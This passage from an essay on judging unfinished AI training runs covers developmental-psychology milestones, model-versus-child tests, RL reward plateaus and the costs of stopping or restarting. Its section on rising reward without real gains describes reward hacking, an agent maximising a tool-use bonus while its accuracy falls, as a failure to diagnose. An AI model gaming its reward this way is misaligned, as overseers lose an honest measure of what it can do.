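The most detailed objection in the comments is that weaker versions would come first. Before anyone had an efficient brain-like algorithm, someone would run an inefficient one on a huge cluster, where it would already do valuable work. Developers could also combine it with language models or train it on human text to get results sooner. Byrnes doubts that imitating human text would help. A person who hears a remark she doesn't understand says "huh?", and he thinks a reflex to repeat it would only hinder her learning. The critic replies that developers need only find some use for the data, whether or not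 the brain learns that way.

Another commenter points to evolution, which builds in small steps that each have to be useful. If the brain's algorithm evolved that way, part of it should do something useful on its own. A third commenter answers that engineers copying a finished steam engine piece by piece might see nothing move until they fit the last piece. Byrnes accepts that a partial system might work a little, but he doesn't expect it to be impressive.

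The critic also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself. In one run, it rose from about the level of the thousandth-best human player at hour 15 to somewhat above the best at hour 40, using less than three times the compute. The rise was fast, but the program was already a strong player at hour 15, so its developers had plenty of evidence before the end. The critic adds that timings within one run can make progress look faster than it is, partly because the learning rate falls, and estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much compute.

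I think the critics have the stronger argument, but even if Byrnes is right, his claim helps little in judging a run. He says neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and that the simulations built on them are unimpressive toys. If the correct theory would also produce an unimpressive toy until shortly before the end, nobody could identify it by its results. He is also describing a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. He says language models show their abilities early, so his argument gives no reason to expect that a language model showing none will develop them later.

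### Stages and milestones

Developmental psychology describes signs to look for along the way, so it offers more than an instruction to wait. Jean Piaget divided childhood into four stages. In the sensorimotor stage, infants learn through their senses and movements, and come to understand that things still exist when out of sight (object permanence). In the preoperational stage, they get better at using symbols such as words. In the concrete operational stage, they learn to reason about numbers, other people's viewpoints and conservation (pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change how much there is). In the formal operational stage, they learn to reason abstractly. Jacobs (2019) notes that Piaget treated age only as an indicator of a stage and cared about the order and structure of the abilities. That approach would suit AI, because a model has no clear equivalent of a child's age.

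If AI systems passed the same milestones as children in the same order, a team could test an unfinished model and know roughly what it should learn next. A model that had just acquired object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist, would be at an early stage of the expected progression. Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, proposed using the methods of infant research to develop and test AI. The idea seems most promising for an agent that learns by moving around a simulated world, where objects often block others from view. A model that learns from text has much less need to learn about hidden objects before it learns about abstract subjects such as tax law.

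Later research also revised Piaget's sequence. He judged object permanence by whether babies searched for a hidden object, and concluded that it developed well into the first year. Renée Baillargeon and others measured how long babies looked at events that should surprise anyone who knows the object is still there, and found signs of object permanence at three to four months. Their test could detect it earlier because babies didn't have to plan and carry out a search. Similarly, a checkpoint can seem less capable than it is when a test demands a complete written answer and the model has only begun to favour the right one.

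Elizabeth Spelke's core knowledge hypothesis is a bigger problem for the comparison. She argues that people are born with systems for representing objects, space, numbers and other agents. If she is right, an infant may start out with knowledge it can't yet show, whereas an untrained network has only random weights and knows nothing.

### Grammar in children and language models

In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) make the most direct comparison of learning order. They trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 model from different random starts on 181 megabytes of Wikipedia text, and tested each copy every 100 steps on 96 probes. Each probe is a set of sentence pairs, with one sentence grammatical or sensible and the other not, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the good sentence a higher probability. They counted a skill as acquired when the model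 reached 90% of its final score on that probe.

The copies ended above chance on 64 of the 96 probes and learned them in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.74 between any two copies. Evanson and colleagues then compared three probes with an earlier study of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to almost 6 years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words like "who" and "what", and then sentences with relative clauses, such as "The boy that I saw sang". Forty-six of the 48 copies learned the matching probes in that order. Three skills can come in six orders, so about eight copies would have matched by chance.

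The result is striking but narrow. The study counted a child as having a structure if it appeared in a sample of the child's speech at home, while the models only had to prefer the right verb form in English. In "The keys to the cabinet are here", the verb has to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer "cabinet". On the hardest probe, where the two nouns differed in number and the sentence had a relative clause, the small models did no better than chance, so they had been getting the easier sentences right by a shortcut and hadn't learned the grammar. A larger GPT-2, trained on over 200 times as much text, got more than 75% of these hard cases right.

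The models also didn't go through stages in Piaget's sense. Scores on 95% of the probes, including the ones they learned last, began to rise within the first 300 steps, so the models were learning almost everything at once, but at different speeds. If a late skill showed no improvement at all, that would therefore be a worse sign in one of these models than in a child, who might not have reached that stage yet.

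It is still unclear why the order matches. Simple sentences are both more common and less complicated than nested ones, and Evanson and colleagues couldn't tell which of these explains the order. Either explanation would make the match more a fact about language than about minds. For a team with a run in progress, the agreement among the 48 copies is more useful than the agreement with children. If earlier copies of a model had all learned questions by step 5,000 and the new one hasn't, something has probably changed.

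Models and children differ partly because they learn from different material. The BabyLM challenge tries to remove this difference by having entrants train language models on roughly the amount and kind of language that a child meets. *Teaching Language Models to Grow Up*, a summary of one research programme that uses such data, reports that small models trained on speech to children reach many of the milestones, but still mishandle sentences whose meaning depends on how the parts fit together, unless researchers arrange the training material carefully. Evanson and colleagues also cite work in which models trained on speech to children matched much larger models on grammar tests. Child-sized data is therefore enough for a model to learn a good deal of grammar, but nothing about these models suggests that they would grow into general intelligence as a child does.

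The order of the data matters for vision too. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes video from cameras on infants' heads, in which the view changes slowly at first and faster as the child gets older. Models trained on the videos in that order recognized objects better. Some of what looks like a built-in sequence of development may therefore come from the order in which children see things, which developers of large models rarely copy.

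### Infant and toddler tests

Researchers have also tested finished models on the kinds of task that small children can do. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) derived 12 abilities from Piaget's stages and wrote 1,503 questions to test them. One question on object permanence showed a video of a ball hidden under one of several shuffled cups and asked where the ball was. They put the questions to 230 multimodal models, which take in images as well as text, and to 20 people recruited online. The table gives a few of the scores as percentages.

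| Ability | Piaget's stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | Sensorimotor | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 | 32.2 |
| Perceptual constancy (a distant road only looks narrower) | Sensorimotor | 90.7 | 81.2 | 87.8 | 75.0 |
| Seeing what others see | Concrete operational | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 | 34.8 |
| Understanding intentions | Formal operational | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 73.8 |
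| Using tools | Formal operational | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 95.5 |

Overall, the models did worse on the abilities that children develop early than on the late ones. There were exceptions, such as perceptual constancy, so the order was scrambled more than reversed. Larger models improved less on seven of the nine early and middle abilities than on the late ones, and they got worse at seeing what others see. Object permanence also correlated only weakly with most of the later abilities. A team that saw its model fail the cup test would therefore learn little about whether the model could reason about intentions, even though the early abilities support the later ones in Piaget's theory.

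Passing such a test doesn't prove much either. Li and colleagues made altered versions of 45 items, with the same question but the opposite answer. Many models that did well on the originals did badly on the altered ones, as if they had matched a familiar picture to its usual answer. People do equally well on both versions, but almost no model did. Adding a short description of the concept to the question, however, raised average accuracy by more than 6%, so scores without that help understate what the models can do with it.

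*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with both children and adults. Its 388 questions involve tracing a line through a tangle, matching an object to its shadow, counting blocks in a stack and similar puzzles. The researchers chose the skills to test using textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while adults scored 94.1%. In a pilot study, Gemini was about 20% behind six-year-olds. The same model scores 92.8% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images in 30 subjects. Other leading models did much worse on BabyVision. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* lists 34.4% for GPT-5.2 and 14.2% for Claude 4.5 Opus.

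Some of the gap comes from having to answer in words, whereas a child can show the way through a maze by drawing it. When Chen and colleagues let image and video generators draw their answers, the results were promising but still unreliable on some tasks that the other models had failed, including tracing lines. The adult exams can also overstate the models' visual ability. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that models scored up to 42.9% on MMMU without being given the images.

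All of these models are now old, and current ones may score far higher on the same puzzles, but odd gaps in ability remain. In one example from Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which presents a test from October, models are shown a long library shelf and asked whether two more white books would fit. The books would fit in the existing spaces, but Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash had three tries apiece and got it wrong every time. Elorian presumably picked its examples because the models failed them, so they show that such mistakes still happen, but not how often.

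None of these studies followed a single model through training, so they don't show the order in which a model acquires these abilities. They do show that a model can finish training with abilities that children develop late but without ones that children develop early. Whether a model has passed a childhood milestone is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to stop or continue a run.

A more promising approach is to look for stages in how networks themselves develop. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* reports that small transformers train in distinct stages, many of which don't show in the loss. They appear in other measurements, such as the local learning coefficient, which roughly measures how complex the model's current solution is. Like the hidden progress in grokking, these stages have the advantage of describing what networks do. But researchers still have to find out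 which stages lead to useful abilities in a large model.

### Profiling a checkpoint against people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to compare AI with people that doesn't depend on the order in which abilities develop. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

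Testers would give an AI system many tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so they can't leak into training data. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a high-school education. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample on each one. A system that fell well below the median on a single faculty would probably fail at some things that most people can do.

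For judging general capability, a profile of all ten faculties has an advantage over a single number like the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which strength in mathematics can hide weakness elsewhere. Suppose two half-trained models have the same average score, but one is improving in all ten faculties and the other only in reasoning and problem solving. A team that wants general capability should worry more about the second. The complete profile isn't available yet because, as Burnell and colleagues find, the existing tests for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition have large gaps.

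They also didn't design it for checkpoints. They prefer to test whole systems, with the instructions, tools and other software that users would get, because testing a model alone is less and less representative of how it will perform in use. A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining has none of these additions and has barely learned to follow instructions, so its profile would mix up what it has learned with how badly it takes tests.

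Another difficulty with comparing a checkpoint to adults is that percentiles are useful near the human range but barely measure progress below it. Suppose nearly every adult scores at least 60% on a memory task. A checkpoint that improves from 5% to 40% has made a lot of progress, but it still outscores almost no adults, so its percentile in the profile stays near zero.

A team could adapt the method by giving copies of several checkpoints the same short post-training and the same tools, running the tasks for each faculty, and keeping the raw scores instead of percentiles. Comparing the results with those of an earlier model at the same fraction of training would show whether some faculty had stopped improving. The human scores would be useful mainly at the end, for judging how general the finished system is. This testing would cost much more than an ordinary benchmark run, so a team would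 probably do it at only a few points in training.

### Why people trust a baby to develop

People expect a baby to learn to talk and reason because billions of babies before it have done so. They don't infer this from the baby's behaviour, and its current lack of ability hardly affects their expectation.

Bayes' rule shows what happens without the record. The odds of success after seeing a weak result are

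odds after = odds before × P(weak result if the run will succeed) / P(weak result if it will fail)

Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 95% of the learners that will succeed look weak early on, as do all of those that will fail. If 99 out of 100 babies will become capable adults, the odds that a baby will do so are 99 to 1 before we see early weakness and about 94 to 1 after. A new kind of training run that had a 10% chance of success at the outset has about a 9.5% chance after the same result. Early weakness barely lowers the chance of success in either case, and the run is still unlikely to succeed.

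The argument from infancy works as a reply to someone who wants to stop a run because it looks weak early, but it doesn't give a positive reason to continue. It also stops working later in the run. If only 30% of successful models still look weak at the halfway mark, a weak result then would cut the chance of success from 10% to about 3%. Similarly, parents and doctors don't worry about a six-month-old who can't speak, but they do worry about a three-year-old who can't, because they know when other children learned.

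Developers can build a record from earlier models and scaling ladders, though never one with billions of cases. A model with such a record behind it is close to Turing's machine of well-tried design. A team using a new architecture and a new kind of data has the least evidence to draw on, and is also the most likely to compare its model to a child.

Parents and training teams also have different choices. Parents don't raise a child as a bet on how intelligent it will become, and they can't start again with the same child if something goes wrong. A team can go back to a saved checkpoint, or train copies of it on different data and compare the results a week later. It can also test a checkpoint on thousands of questions without affecting what the model learns next, which is impossible with a toddler.

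## Reinforcement learning runs: reward that stays flat and then climbs

In mid-2023, OpenAI's RLSlow research project produced the first results that convinced its researchers they could scale up the training of reasoning models. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that he and a colleague spent that night at the office, coming to terms with the idea that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetimes.

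He says little about the results except that the work unlocked pretrained models' ability to form their own chains of thought. He doesn't identify the model or tasks, report scores, or show a curve, so outsiders can't tell whether the reward had been flat for weeks or had climbed from the start. He is also writing three years later about a project that succeeded. Other early results that inspired similar confidence presumably didn't lead to successful projects, and fewer people write essays about those. In RLSlow, experts correctly saw promise in an early RL result, but the example gives other teams nothing specific to look for. The judgment matters a good deal because RL produced much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3, which had almost the same pretraining loss.

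### One score for a whole answer

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token. In RL, it writes a complete answer, which can run to thousands of tokens, and a checker typically gives the whole answer a single score, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A popular method called GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − the average reward of all attempts at that problem

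An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at the same problem. (GRPO also divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards.) Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

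Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, usually trained on 48 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each. If a model had a 10% chance of solving each problem, about 39 of the 48 would have both successes and failures. At 1%, about 7 would, and at 0.01%, only one would every 13 steps. The model learns from these mixed results, so learning is slowest when the model is weakest. Each rare success makes the next a little more likely, which produces more mixed results to learn from, so the reward can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly.

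The reward is also noisy, because it depends on which problems are in the batch and on chance in the model's attempts. Khatri and colleagues got a steadier measure by holding out 1,000 problems and having the model attempt each one 16 times every 100 training steps.

### The S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues found that, in stable runs, the share of held-out problems solved follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the log of compute:

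R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve math problems. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of that run, excluding about the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the reward rises fast and doesn't yet follow the curve. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65. A power law fitted to the same stretch gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem.

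The forecast was accurate, but the model had made most of its gain before the forecast period began. The fitted values for this run (C_mid of 10,909 GPU-hours and B of 1.70) imply that the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made 98% by 100,000. The forecast therefore covered half of the compute but only about a twentieth of the gain. The study's other long forecasts also started late. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, the fit used 16,000 of 45,000 GPU-hours, by which time the model had made about 90% of its gain according to the formula.

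The study is therefore good evidence that a team can predict where a rising curve will level off, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast a run from a flat start. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the ceiling usually becomes visible only late in training. Before that, a straight line against log compute, which has no ceiling, fits about as well. In that paper's tests, forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics and less so in coding and planning.

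Some runs break down before they reach any ceiling. Khatri and colleagues' starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. They traced many such failures to truncation, in which answers grow so long that they hit the length limit and are cut off. When 10% to 15% of answers were truncated, performance usually fell and did not recover without intervention. In their stable 8-billion-parameter runs, the truncation rate stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. A team can track this rate from the start, and a rise in it is a more specific warning than a dip in a noisy reward.

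### Early leaders with lower ceilings

The method that leads early can be the worse choice for a long run, because methods differ in both speed and ceiling. In this invented example, both methods start at 0.20 and have a B of 2. The quick method has a ceiling of 0.50 and a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 0.65 and a C_mid of 5,000.

| GPU-hours | Quick method | Slow method |
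|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 2,000 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 4,000 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 16,000 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 32,000 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

At 4,000 GPU-hours the quick method was well ahead, but the slow method was improving faster. In the last doubling of compute, the slow method rose from 0.26 to 0.38, while the quick method rose only from 0.44 to 0.48.

Khatri and colleagues saw this when they let the model write longer answers. Raising the limit from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000 increased C_mid from 2,542 to 11,272 GPU-hours, so progress was much slower at first, but the ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645. That rise is small but probably real, because the fitted ceilings of three identical runs varied by no more than 0.015 either way. Larger batches also slowed early progress and raised the ceiling.

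A low ceiling can also come from a fault. In these runs, some GPUs generated the attempts and others adjusted the weights, and the two groups used different software that gave slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. The training formula uses the ratio between those probabilities, so small mismatches matter. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's last layer more precisely on both sides, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A team looking only at the earlier curve could easily have concluded that the model had reached its limit. (The same fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in their final, improved method.)

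### Getting off zero

The small networks that learned modular addition had correct answers to learn from at every step, even while their test scores were flat. An RL model with an all-or-nothing reward has nothing to learn from if it never succeeds. Its weights don't change, so after 1,000 steps it is no closer to a solution than it was at the start.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They used Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the game, so models could not have seen solutions during pretraining. In one family of problems, the program had to accept robots whose tape contained a particular pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.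 When RL rewarded only perfect programs, the reward stayed at zero.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of test cases it passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with the share of programs that passed every test still far below 1%. At that point they switched back to rewarding only programs that passed every test. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved nearly all the problems.

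The partial credit had made success rare instead of impossible. Each step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of 0.1% would give about three correct programs every four steps. In another experiment, on programs that simulate a bouncing ball, the model could already solve a few problems and didn't need partial credit. The reward stayed low until about step 200, then jumped to 0.7.

Easier problems can also get training started. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, asked a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a given endpoint. The model never succeeded on networks with ten branches of ten nodes each, and its reward stayed at zero under four RL methods. But when half of the training problems had only five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large networks too,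 using ordinary RL.

The easier problems have to teach something that the hard ones need. When the easy networks had only two branches, the model learned to explore two and then commit to an answer. When the branches were only two nodes long, it could look up the answer and never learned to backtrack. In both cases, the average reward rose to about 0.5 and stopped, because the model solved the easy half of the problems and none of the hard half. Mixing all the sizes worked, so a team may not need to know in advance which sizes will help.

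Sun and colleagues also found that the choice of easier problems mattered. Practice at matching other colour patterns prepared their model for the main task, but practice at reading the colours as binary numbers did not, though it was about equally difficult.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why mixing short and long problems can help. Training on short problems keeps improving what the model needs for long ones, even after the reward on the short problems has stopped rising. The reward on the long problems stays flat for a while and then jumps. During that plateau, the average reward can be flat while the model is still improving.

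Partial credit doesn't always work either. Two of the methods that Prakash and Buvanesh tested are meant to reward good intermediate steps. They score a step by completing the answer several times from before and after it and comparing how often the completions succeed, so when every completion fails, every step scores zero. Sun and colleagues' partial credit avoided this problem because a program can pass some test cases without passing them all. For tasks with one correct sequence, *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses another direct measure, edit distance, which is the number of small changes needed to turn the model's output into the right one.

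### Telling a plateau from a dead end

Zero reward sometimes means the scoring is broken. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on RL with one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) recommends first checking whether attempts at the same problem ever get different scores. The next things to check are the reward given for correct formatting and the extractor, the code that finds the final answer in the model's text. A team can test the extractor by submitting known correct answers.

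If the scoring works, the team should count successes instead of relying on a rounded average. After N attempts without a success, the success rate is probably below 3/N (with 95% confidence, if the attempts are independent). For example, if all 76,800 attempts in a hundred steps of 768 fail, the rate is probably below about 1 in 25,600. Since the model isn't changing, another hundred steps would have the same chance of producing a success. The team should try partial credit or easier problems, and give up on the task if neither produces any full solutions.

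Sun and colleagues saw a case like this with a harder Manufactoria family. The partial-credit reward rose a little and levelled off, as it had on the family the model eventually learned, but the rate of full solutions stayed at zero.

Occasional successes are a better sign, but they may be luck. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* points out that a model can reach the right final answer through faulty steps, and that training on such successes teaches it little. Reading some of the successful attempts is an easy way to check whether the reasoning is sound.

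The team can also measure success over many tries. If p is the chance of success in one try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of tries has a 1.6% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries, but a 64% chance in 1,024. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked success within 1,024 tries during RL on a trillion-parameter model. It rose early and then levelled off, while single-try accuracy kept climbing. The paper's explanation is that RL first brings out methods that were dormant in the pretrained model and later makes the model use them more reliably. If many-try success is rising while the ordinary reward is flat, the team has a good reason to continue. If both have been flat for hundreds of steps, the case for waiting is weak.

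*What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that independent RL runs from the same base model tend to improve on the same problems. The results of one existing checkpoint were a better predictor of which problems would improve than any signal available beforehand. If an earlier run made no progress on a group of problems, repeating the run with a different random start will probably not help.

None of these checks shows when a jump will come. At step 400 of Sun and colleagues' plateau, nothing in the reward indicated that the rise was about 50 steps away. These experiments also used small models and artificial tasks. In a large run with many kinds of problems, each hard one comes up less often, so the plateau could last much longer. It might not be visible in the average reward at all, because progress on easier problems would keep the average rising. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend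 tracking the hardest problems separately.

### Reward that rises without real gains

RL reinforces whatever behavior the scoring rewards, which may not be what the team wants. Suppose a search agent earns 0.7 for a correct answer and 0.3 for using its search tool. At first it answers 40% of questions correctly and searches 30% of the time, for an average reward of 0.37. Later it searches every time but answers only 30% correctly. Its average reward has risen to 0.51, even though it has become worse at answering questions.

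Verma describes a real run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. When reward and accuracy diverge, he recommends looking at each part of the reward separately and auditing what the model does. One of his remedies is to give the extra rewards only when the answer is correct. With that change, the average reward in the invented example would fall from 0.316 to 0.300 if searching were equally common on right and wrong answers, so the problem would be visible in the curve.

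Even when the model isn't exploiting flaws in the reward, a rising reward may not mean that it is improving on other tests. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while they were still improving on held-out problems from the training collection. The held-out problems alone therefore couldn't show whether the gains carried over to other tests. Pachocki sees a related tendency at OpenAI, where current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure.

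Even a large, real rise in reward may reflect only narrow improvement. After the jump in the bouncing-ball experiment, the model solved 50% to 75% of slightly harder variants and 60% to 70% of problems that combined skills it had learned separately. It solved less than 10% of the hardest variants and almost no problems with qualitatively new kinds of motion. A team that wants general capability needs tests well outside the training tasks, with enough questions to give reliable results. One of Verma's evaluations had 36 samples, and its ranking changed when he expanded it to 500. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and about 2 with 500.

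## What it costs to continue, restart or stop

A team can use forecasts and tests to estimate roughly how likely its run is to succeed. To decide whether to continue, restart or stop, it also has to put money values on the possible outcomes.

### When to continue

A run is worth continuing only if

pV − R > A

where p is the chance of success, V the value of a successful model, R the cost of the remaining training, and A the net value of the best other use of the machines. The money already spent doesn't appear anywhere.

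Take a run that has cost $60 million and needs another $40 million. The team thinks it has a 0.3 chance of producing a model worth $150 million, and otherwise the model will be worthless. On average, continuing brings in

0.3 × 150 − 40 = 5

or $5 million. If the machines could do something else with a net value of $20 million, the team should stop. Economists call the $60 million a sunk cost. A team that insisted on counting it would have to subtract it from both options, and stopping would still come out $15 million ahead.

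The earlier spending matters only because it produced a checkpoint that costs $40 million to finish instead of $100 million. If the odds were the same and the team had only $10 million left to spend, continuing would be worth $35 million. A team can therefore have good reason to finish a weak run that it would have stopped at the halfway mark. But the odds rarely stay the same, because weak results are a worse sign late in a run than early on.

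Different guesses would change the conclusion of this example. At a 0.4 chance of success, continuing and stopping are worth the same. If the company could still sell a disappointing model for $30 million, continuing would be worth $26 million at the original odds, and the team should finish the run.

Often the team can also put off the decision. Suppose that the next $5 million of training, which is part of the remaining $40 million, would settle whether the run will succeed. If the news is good, the team pays the other $35 million and gets its model. If the news is bad, it switches to the alternative:

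0.3 × (150 − 35) + 0.7 × 20 − 5 = 43.5

That is more than twice the value of stopping immediately, because in 70% of cases the team avoids spending $35 million on a failure. Even if the alternative disappeared in the meantime, the plan would be worth $29.5 million.

Few readings are decisive. If this one were right 80% of the time for both good and bad runs, the plan would be worth about $30 million. If it were right less than about 65% of the time, the team would do better to stop immediately.

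### When restarting saves time

When a team finds a fault that has been there since the first step, it has to decide whether a corrected run would catch up. Call the planned length of the run 1 and the completed share f. Finishing takes a further 1 − f. If a corrected run would reach the same quality k times as fast, it takes 1/k from the beginning. Restarting is quicker only if 1/k < 1 − f, or

f < 1 − 1/k

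| Speed of the corrected run (k) | Restarting saves time before |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% of the run |
| 1.25 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 75% |

A scaling law can be used to convert a gap in loss into a value for k. Microsoft's curve for MAI-Base-2 gives a final loss of 0.804. If a fault raised the final loss to 0.814, a healthy run could reach that loss with about 61% of the compute. k would then be about 1.65, and restarting would save time until the run was 39% complete. Smaller faults are hard to act on, because a k of 1.1 is within the error of the forecasts for that model.

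The rule also assumes that the team has found the real cause. If the diagnosis has only a chance q of being right, and the new run would otherwise be as slow as the old one, the limit shrinks to q(1 − 1/k). With k at 1.25 and even odds on the diagnosis, restarting saves time on average only in the first 10% of the run. Testing the fix on a small model first can raise q cheaply. (Hugging Face restarted its SmolLM3 model about a tenth of the way through.)

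If the fault appeared partway through, the team can go back to a checkpoint from before it. If that checkpoint is a fraction s of the way through the run, the limit becomes 1 − (1 − s)/k. With a checkpoint at the halfway mark and k = 1.25, going back saves time if the team catches the fault before the 60% mark. Teams sometimes go back after the limit has passed, accepting a longer run to get a better model. The Cerebras team did this when it noticed its fault only in the last tenth of the run.

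### The longest run worth planning

Even a training run with no faults can be a poor use of money if it takes too long, because a rival can start later with better chips and methods and finish first. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates the longest a run can take before this makes it not worthwhile.

They imagine a developer with a fixed budget and a fixed deadline T, who has to choose a time S to buy chips and start training. The compute that a dollar buys per year grows at a steady rate g. A later start gets better chips but leaves less time to use them, so the total compute per dollar is

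F(S) = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is what a dollar buys at time zero. At the best starting time, the derivative is zero:

H₀e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1] = 0

T − S = 1/g

The best length for a run is 1/g years, where g is the yearly rate at which chips improve. Waiting another day to start improves the chips by a fraction g/365 but shortens the run by a day. The better chips more than make up for the lost day only if the run would be longer than 1/g.

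Missing the best run length reduces compute moderately. By the same formula, a run half as long as the best one gets 82% of the maximum compute, and a run twice as long gets 74%.

In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues estimated g at 0.281 a year for hardware alone, so performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Better algorithms let a developer get the same result with less compute, so the rate of algorithmic improvement also adds to g. Budget growth adds to g too if a developer who waits can expect to have more money to spend.

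Progress has been faster since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, estimates that chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year and training costs by a factor of 3.5. For algorithms, Epoch AI uses a factor of 3 a year in a separate analysis of run length. A growth factor of x a year means g = ln x, so the three values of g are 0.40, 1.25 and 1.10. The last column of the table applies the formula to these values.

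| What improves while the developer waits | Best length, 2022 rates | Best length, recent rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years | 8.0 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months | 4.4 months |

The middle row is probably the most realistic. The bottom row assumes that a developer can't add chips once the run has started. A developer that can add chips can spend new money on the current run, so a growing budget is no longer a reason to wait. Sevilla and colleagues calculate a best length of 10.2 months, at the 2022 rates, for a run that can add chips but has to keep its original algorithms.

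Epoch AI also prefers the case with hardware and algorithms only. Using a slightly lower figure for hardware, it estimates 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithmic progress, which could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 6 times a year. At recent hardware rates, the estimate is 11 months at the low end of that range and 5.5 months at the high end.

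The training time of the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, it will reach the limit around May 2027, with an uncertainty interval from August 2025 to September 2029. After that, developers who want more compute will have to use more chips at once.

One objection to the model is that companies don't usually train toward a fixed deadline and may be happy to wait for a better result. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many companies start runs at different times, so among the models released in any one quarter, the one trained with the most compute will tend to come from a company whose run was close to the best length. This argument holds for companies competing to have the largest model, but it matters less to a team that only needs a good model for its own purposes.

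Renting changes the calculation more, because a developer that needs only a small part of a cloud provider's capacity can wait until shortly before its deadline and then rent many chips for a short time. The formula therefore applies mainly to the largest runs, whose developers have to buy or reserve most of a data center. Uncertainty about the next year also favours shorter runs, because it gives a company good reason not to commit its machines for long.

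### Waiting for faster computers

The idea is older than large AI models. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona's observatory wrote a half-joking paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, about when a scientist should go to the beach instead of starting a calculation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. A job that would take N months on today's computer then finishes after

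s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months if the scientist first waits s months and then buys a new one.

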